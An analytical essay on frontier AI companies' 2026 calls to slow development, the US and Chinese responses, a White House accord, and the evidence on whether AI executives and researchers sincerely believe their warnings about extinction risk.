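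The executives' support fits the claim that each of them was racing because of the others, but it is weak evidence, because an executive risks little by agreeing in public when somebody else is likely to block the plan. A proposal to slow down also suits a company that is ahead or one that expects to fall behind.

A joint limit on how fast companies improve their models would do the most to remove the pressure to race, but American competition law also makes it the hardest part of the plan. Felstead explains that competitors who agree to limit output or share sensitive information may face antitrust action, even if they do it for safety. Amodei asked for a waiver. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one, or for new laws, to start making their systems safer. He is right about evaluators and safety standards, which a company can adopt by itself, but a joint limit carries more legal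 risk.

OpenAI's charter describes one way out of the race. It promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned about the danger and agreed on the need to slow down, but they still compete. Even a sincere promise like this achieves little if each company can decide for itself whether its rival is careful enough.

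### How Washington and Beijing responded

Trump rejected the idea within two days and called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy", KPBS reports. After meeting Xi Jinping later that month, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the race model, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. Trump drew the opposite conclusion, which makes sense only if he cares more about increasing the lead than about using it to take precautions.

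China objected mainly because Amodei had combined a slowdown with limits on Chinese access to chips. A Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told KPBS that Beijing would ask what cooperation could look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. China's response therefore doesn't show whether it would accept a slowdown that didn't change the two countries' relative positions. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China agreed.

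The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November. These are useful if an accident could be mistaken for an attack, but they do not slow anyone down.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. It does not limit how fast companies may improve their models, and it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as companies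 pressing ahead and policing themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

### What the companies had done by December

By early December, two of the companies had slowed parts of their work without waiting for an agreement. Some details below come from UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

| Company | Restraint | Progress |
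|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began working with embedded evaluators; delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks; moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security; held back general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better | Released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
| OpenAI | Paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before its launch; still had its largest planned training run on hold in mid-September; proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become | Released Astra 6.2 |
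| Google | Signed the accord; called for an industry standards body | Released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| xAI | Signed the accord | Continued to compete at the frontier |

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so it could lose as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in three months in 2025. The actual loss is smaller because smaller research runs continued. METR's estimate also means that Anthropic was speeding up overall while its chief executive asked the industry to slow down.

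Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check the original training date. It also recalls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep. One would expect such a pledge both from a company that builds only because others do and from one that never intends to stop. The November delay is more informative because Anthropic did not make it conditional on its rivals. If its leaders thought others would instantly fill any gap, they would have had little reason to wait for the world's sake. They might still have waited to protect their own model from theft, one of the reasons Amodei gave.

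Google's releases show that frontier AI would have kept advancing even if two leading companies had paused. In November Google was advertising Gemini 4 Neon as the leader on an independent index of coding agents, two months after Alberto thought that other developers would struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google must have started work on these models long before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases aren't evidence that Google sped up in response.

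A joint slowdown would also need a way to measure progress. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published figures on how much its models had improved at predicting text during their initial training, and that it suggested every developer do the same. In the race model, such openness usually makes the teams more reckless, because each can see how close its rivals are. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and real companies that agreed to slow down could not trust one another to do so without figures like these.

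## Are the reasons people give the ones that move them?

An executive who promises to slow down if her rivals do may mean it, or she may have noticed that she loses nothing by making the promise. Outsiders can only compare how likely her behaviour would be if she were sincere with how likely it would be if she were not. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that an executive is sincere. If 80% of sincere executives would warn the public about AI, and 60% of insincere ones would too because warnings attract attention, a warning raises the observer's confidence only to 57%. Suppose also that 30% of sincere executives would give up a fortune because of their fears about AI, compared with 3% of insincere ones. Starting again from 50%, seeing an executive give up a fortune should raise the observer's confidence to 91%, while seeing one keep it should lower it only to 42%, since most sincere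 executives would keep it too.

A public warning can be weaker evidence than private records, statements from before people had money at stake, costly choices, or a company's behaviour when its mission and profits conflict. But evidence that AI developers believe their own warnings is not evidence that they build AI for the reasons they give, since a founder could fear AI and still build it mainly for the money.

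### Brockman's journal and the OpenAI trial

People usually have less reason to manage their image in a private note than in a press release. The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026 made public entries from the personal journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake in the company was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

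Brockman's journal is good evidence that he was thinking about how to get rich, but much weaker evidence that money motivated him enough that he would have left OpenAI without the prospect of a fortune. People use journals to try out thoughts they may not act on, and Musk's lawyers had an incentive to pick the most damaging line. The size of Brockman's stake adds little evidence, because he could not have counted on $30 billion in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with a few dozen employees.

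That September, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever admitted in an email to Musk and Sam Altman that the prospect of making money had been driving their decisions. This is more informative because they were describing an effect on their behaviour, and the admission didn't make them look good to the people they were negotiating with. But those decisions were about the terms of a new company, so the email doesn't show that money originally drew either man to AI.

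*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a New Yorker interview with Page Hedley, whom Dario Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley had proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race, and he recalled that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Hedley was remembering a disagreement from nine years earlier. Brockman's questions also fit more than one motive, since someone who thought the world would be safer if OpenAI won would ask the same thing.

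OpenAI's leaders said they moved away from a pure nonprofit because of the cost of computing. Sutskever told the jury that progress in AI requires "a big computer". Musk had written in 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer AI?*. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years. Donations on that scale could not have paid for the computers, so the cost is a convincing reason to bring in investors.

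The costs do not determine how much the founders should own. OpenAI probably had to offer shares to keep staff whom richer companies wanted to hire, but that doesn't show that its president needed a stake worth tens of billions. Founders would have wanted a for-profit arm whether they were devoted to the mission or to money, so the change of structure reveals less about their motives than how they divided the shares and what they do with them now.

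Each side also accused the other of hiding its motives. Musk told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit, and that Musk sued because he could not control the company and wanted to help his own, xAI. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk asked for the damages to go to charity, so he was probably not suing to enrich himself directly. But he also sought $150 billion and Altman's removal from the board, and winning would have badly hurt a competitor.

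The verdict did not settle any of this. After two hours of deliberation on 18 May, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the jury did not rule on the merits, which would have meant deciding whether the founders' messages had created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had violated it and unjustly enriched themselves. Such a ruling would have revealed something about their conduct but not necessarily their motives, since people can keep or break a promise for good or bad reasons.

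### Warnings from before there was money at stake

Amodei began to warn about AI long before he founded an AI company, so the company is probably not the reason for his warnings. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a discussion on 27 October 2013 in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others debated how to deal with dangerous superintelligence. At the time, OpenAI did not exist and Amodei did not work in technology.

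In July 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worked mainly on safety, in a team of two that a third person was about to join. He worried that as more organisations realised how powerful AI could be, they would enter an arms race and neglect safety. He hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate.

These records make it very unlikely that he invented his fears to sell Claude, which didn't exist until several years later. They don't show why he runs Anthropic now, since a person can keep a belief for a decade while his reasons for working change.

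His early statements also support only half of what he believes. He was already thinking about the danger of AI in 2013, when he had nothing to gain from it. He concluded that a careful company should build frontier AI itself only later, after he had made a career in the field, and that conclusion has since made him extremely rich. In 2017 he was hoping that developers would cooperate, and he now leads one of the main competitors. He may have changed his approach for good reasons, but his early statements can't show why he did.

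### Researchers who left

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that the company and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were gambling with people's lives. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left before any of his equity vested. Employees had to stay for six months before they owned any of the shares they had been promised, and he had been there for four.

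Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Mills gives no figure, and the sum depends on whether one counts shares that Coxon would have had to keep working to earn. If the shares vest in instalments, as they commonly do, he could have secured only the first instalment by waiting until November. He also kept his equity in OpenAI, which makes his sacrifice smaller but his warning more credible, because those shares could lose value if the public turns against AI companies.

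His resignation is therefore strong evidence that he is afraid, but not that Anthropic has put profit ahead of safety. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, though he expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners later. Anthropic responded that it builds models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow*.

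Coxon's account of his colleagues may be more useful than his resignation. In the posts translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, but express their fears in private. People who exaggerated the danger for publicity would do the opposite. He also says that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understand them but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. This is one man's testimony, but he had worked at both companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly backed him up and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

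Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, took a larger risk. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, according to a Vox investigation quoted by Futurism. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Alexander puts his equity at $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

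It is less clear whether Kokotajlo actually lost his equity. After the terms became public, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so when people declined to sign. But the test of Kokotajlo's sincerity is what he expected to lose when he decided not to sign, and he thought the money was gone. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would say, which makes it less likely that he was looking for publicity.

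Both departures show that some insiders care more about safety than about a large sum of money. They reveal little about the people who stay, most of whom have never faced such a stark choice. People who leave can still hold equity in the company, so criticising it could reduce their own wealth. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was trying not to think about his locked-up equity in the company, which he called a "huge proportion of my net worth".

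### What companies say they gave up

Companies make similar claims about revenue. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he gives no figures for most of these sacrifices. Delays are especially hard to check, since only the company knows when it would otherwise have released a model.

Anthropic's stated reasons for refusing to allow certain military and surveillance uses are easier to verify, because the company lost the federal government as a customer. The refusal may have impressed researchers and customers who choose Anthropic for its principles, but its leaders could not have been sure that this would make up for the loss.

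OpenAI's clearest claim came in September 2026, when Altman said that going public that year would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* estimates that the share sale would have raised at least $60 billion, but also says that OpenAI may have planned to wait anyway. The company was still making operating losses, which would be an ordinary reason to delay. It can also sell the shares later, so it has only postponed raising the money.

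Anthropic went ahead with its own public offering on 19 November. In September, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf had argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the plan to go public revealed Amodei's priorities. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

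Selling shares doesn't show that Amodei is insincere. His race to the top takes a great deal of money, so he would sell them whether he were sincere or cared only about wealth. Karpf's argument about the future is stronger. Since the November sale, Anthropic has had to answer to public shareholders as well as meet huge spending commitments, so slowing down will be much more expensive, however sincere its founders are.

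### The charge that the warnings are a sales technique

Sceptics have suggested that talk of extinction could be good for business by making the product sound powerful, distracting from harms that AI already does, or persuading governments to pass rules that only large companies can afford. Salon argues that the idea of being able to end humanity flatters the companies and can attract investment. It points out that Altman warned energy utilities about AI attacks on the electricity grid while pitching them OpenAI products that might keep the power on.

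This is a good example, but it concerns a different kind of warning. A utility that fears hackers has a reason to buy better defences, possibly from the person who warned it, while one that believes AI might kill everybody has no reason to buy anything. Companies can profit fairly directly from describing how well their models find security flaws, so buyers should discount those descriptions more heavily than warnings about extinction.

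In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls the accusation a convenient line for people who want to go faster, and judges from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei are sincere.

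In October 2026 Alexander replied to all of these theories. He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly stupid. Amodei's record from 2013 supports the second point well. David Krueger, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the publicity theory is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

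Events since 2025 support Alexander's view that such a plot would be stupid, because Anthropic's warnings have antagonized the government it was supposedly trying to capture. This isn't conclusive, since people do carry out bad plans. The warnings also help Anthropic in a way that none of the three theories covers. Amodei says the company's reputation for responsibility helps it recruit, and good researchers are extremely valuable in this industry. A reputation for worrying about AI can therefore be profitable even if the worry is sincere.

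The rebuttal doesn't refute Karpf's version of the regulatory charge, because his version doesn't assume that anyone is lying. He says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants the government to require other developers to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already has. But a sincere person would also adopt a practice he believed in and then recommend it to everybody. To tell sincerity from self-interest, one would need to see how Anthropic responds to rules that would hurt it. Karpf mentions a possible example, former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

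(Some critics accept that the fears are genuine and find this worse. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who thinks that Anthropic's staff really are worried, and that by building AI anyway they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.)

### The survey of 1,580 researchers

Alexander's claim about outside experts relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. She has run the survey four times since 2016. The latest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

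AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. In its main question about risk, it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives these figures and the ones below.

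| What the survey asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment (three versions of the question combined, 1,489 people) | 51% said at least 10%, and 26% said at least 25% |
| Which worldwide pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years | 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower |
| How much AI safety research there should be | 72% wanted more or much more |

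People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer the survey. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and sending a vague invitation, which in 2023 described the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, in that year, researchers who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else. Campaigners alone therefore cannot have produced that result. Academics and people in industry both gave medians of at least 5%.

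The wording is a more serious problem. Disempowerment covers many outcomes short of extinction, and small changes in phrasing can greatly alter people's answers. For example, in the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in an earlier round, said the questions did not specify how AI would wipe people out or what it would be able to do. Grace replied that it is still important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern.

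Respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance of extinction at 1% or less, according to the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. In another study of more than 4,000 researchers, cited in Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

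For the dispute about motives, it is enough that concern is common among researchers who do not sell frontier AI. The survey shows this clearly, since AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents staff at frontier companies. For the same reason, the survey cannot support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as" concerned as insiders.

Other evidence suggests some difference between people inside and outside AI companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of 25 interviews from August and September 2025, found academics more sceptical than frontier researchers that AI progress would become explosive, although 20 of the 25 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most of their experts' forecasts fell far short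 of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But those forecasts predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026, and insiders may have seen it coming first.

The survey also shows that the combination of fear and enthusiasm is not limited to people with shares in AI companies. 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and only 34% prefer a slower pace, so roughly 17% at least see a risk that large and do not want to slow down. The figure is approximate because slightly different groups answered the two questions. Many of these researchers may expect benefits that outweigh the danger. Others may have careers that depend on the field's growth, which gives them a milder form of a shareholder's interest.

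### Honest beliefs that happen to pay

A person can sincerely believe something because believing it benefits her. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Someone who wants a conclusion to be true looks for evidence in its favour, accepts that evidence easily, and examines opposing evidence until she finds a flaw. She isn't lying, so neither her private emails nor a lie detector would expose her.

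In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with a real lawsuit over a road accident. Students read the same documents, played either the injured motorcyclist or the driver he was suing, guessed how much the judge had awarded, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. When they knew their roles before reading, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average more than $18,000 higher than the drivers', and 72% of pairs settled. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was less than $7,000 and 94% settled. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen as people read the evidence already knowing which side they were on.

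People are also poor judges of their own bias. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, asked trainee doctors whether drug companies' promotions affected what they prescribed. While 61% said the promotions did not influence them, only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. At least some of them must have been wrong about themselves or their colleagues. An AI executive's assurance that money has not influenced her judgement is similarly weak evidence.

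The size of the effect in AI is harder to estimate. The students had little at stake and were guessing the single correct answer to a lawsuit. Questions about superintelligence are much vaguer and the sums are enormous, so there is more room for bias and more reward for it. But the builders would die in the catastrophe too, so they have a reason to be accurate that the students lacked. Researchers also assigned the students' roles at random, while people choose to work at AI companies.

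That choice could make insiders agree with one another even if none of them were biased. Suppose 1,000 researchers carefully study whether joining a frontier company would make AI safer, and 200 honestly conclude that it would. If only those 200 join, everyone inside the company will agree that the work is worthwhile, even though the other 800 researchers were equally well informed and disagreed.

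Motivated reasoning probably doesn't affect all of the builders' beliefs in the same way. People who make a living from a product usually have an interest in thinking it safe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried, and money could have influenced him as easily as it could influence Amodei. If owning shares in Anthropic distorts its founders' view of the danger, it probably makes the danger look smaller to them. Their fear therefore deserves to be taken seriously, because they hold it despite a strong incentive to drop it.

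Beliefs that turn this fear into a justification for continuing deserve suspicion, such as the beliefs that someone worse would take the company's place, that its own people are unusually careful, and that nobody can stop alone. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disputes the last of these. He thinks the companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. He puts the chance of human extinction at about one half.

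Irving was one of 12 people whose interviews the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in his that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. This is exactly the kind of statement that would identify an operative motive, but it depends on a belief that his job gives him a reason to hold. His colleague Mary Phuong was more candid about the problem and urged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. (Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of people from safety teams, so they are not a cross-section of the industry.)

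One protection is to decide in advance what evidence would change one's mind, as the students did in effect when they read the documents before learning their roles. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This promise would be easier to trust if, before it had a model whose release was worth billions, the company named the test results that would lead it to that conclusion.

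Another approach is to let people without shares make the judgement, which is part of the case for Amodei's embedded evaluators. Karpf doubts that they would stay impartial for long. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. If the company's funders paid her a comparable salary, she would already depend on those funders. Bank supervisors face a similar temptation, but Karpf points out that the government places them in banks and can fine a bank that ignores them.
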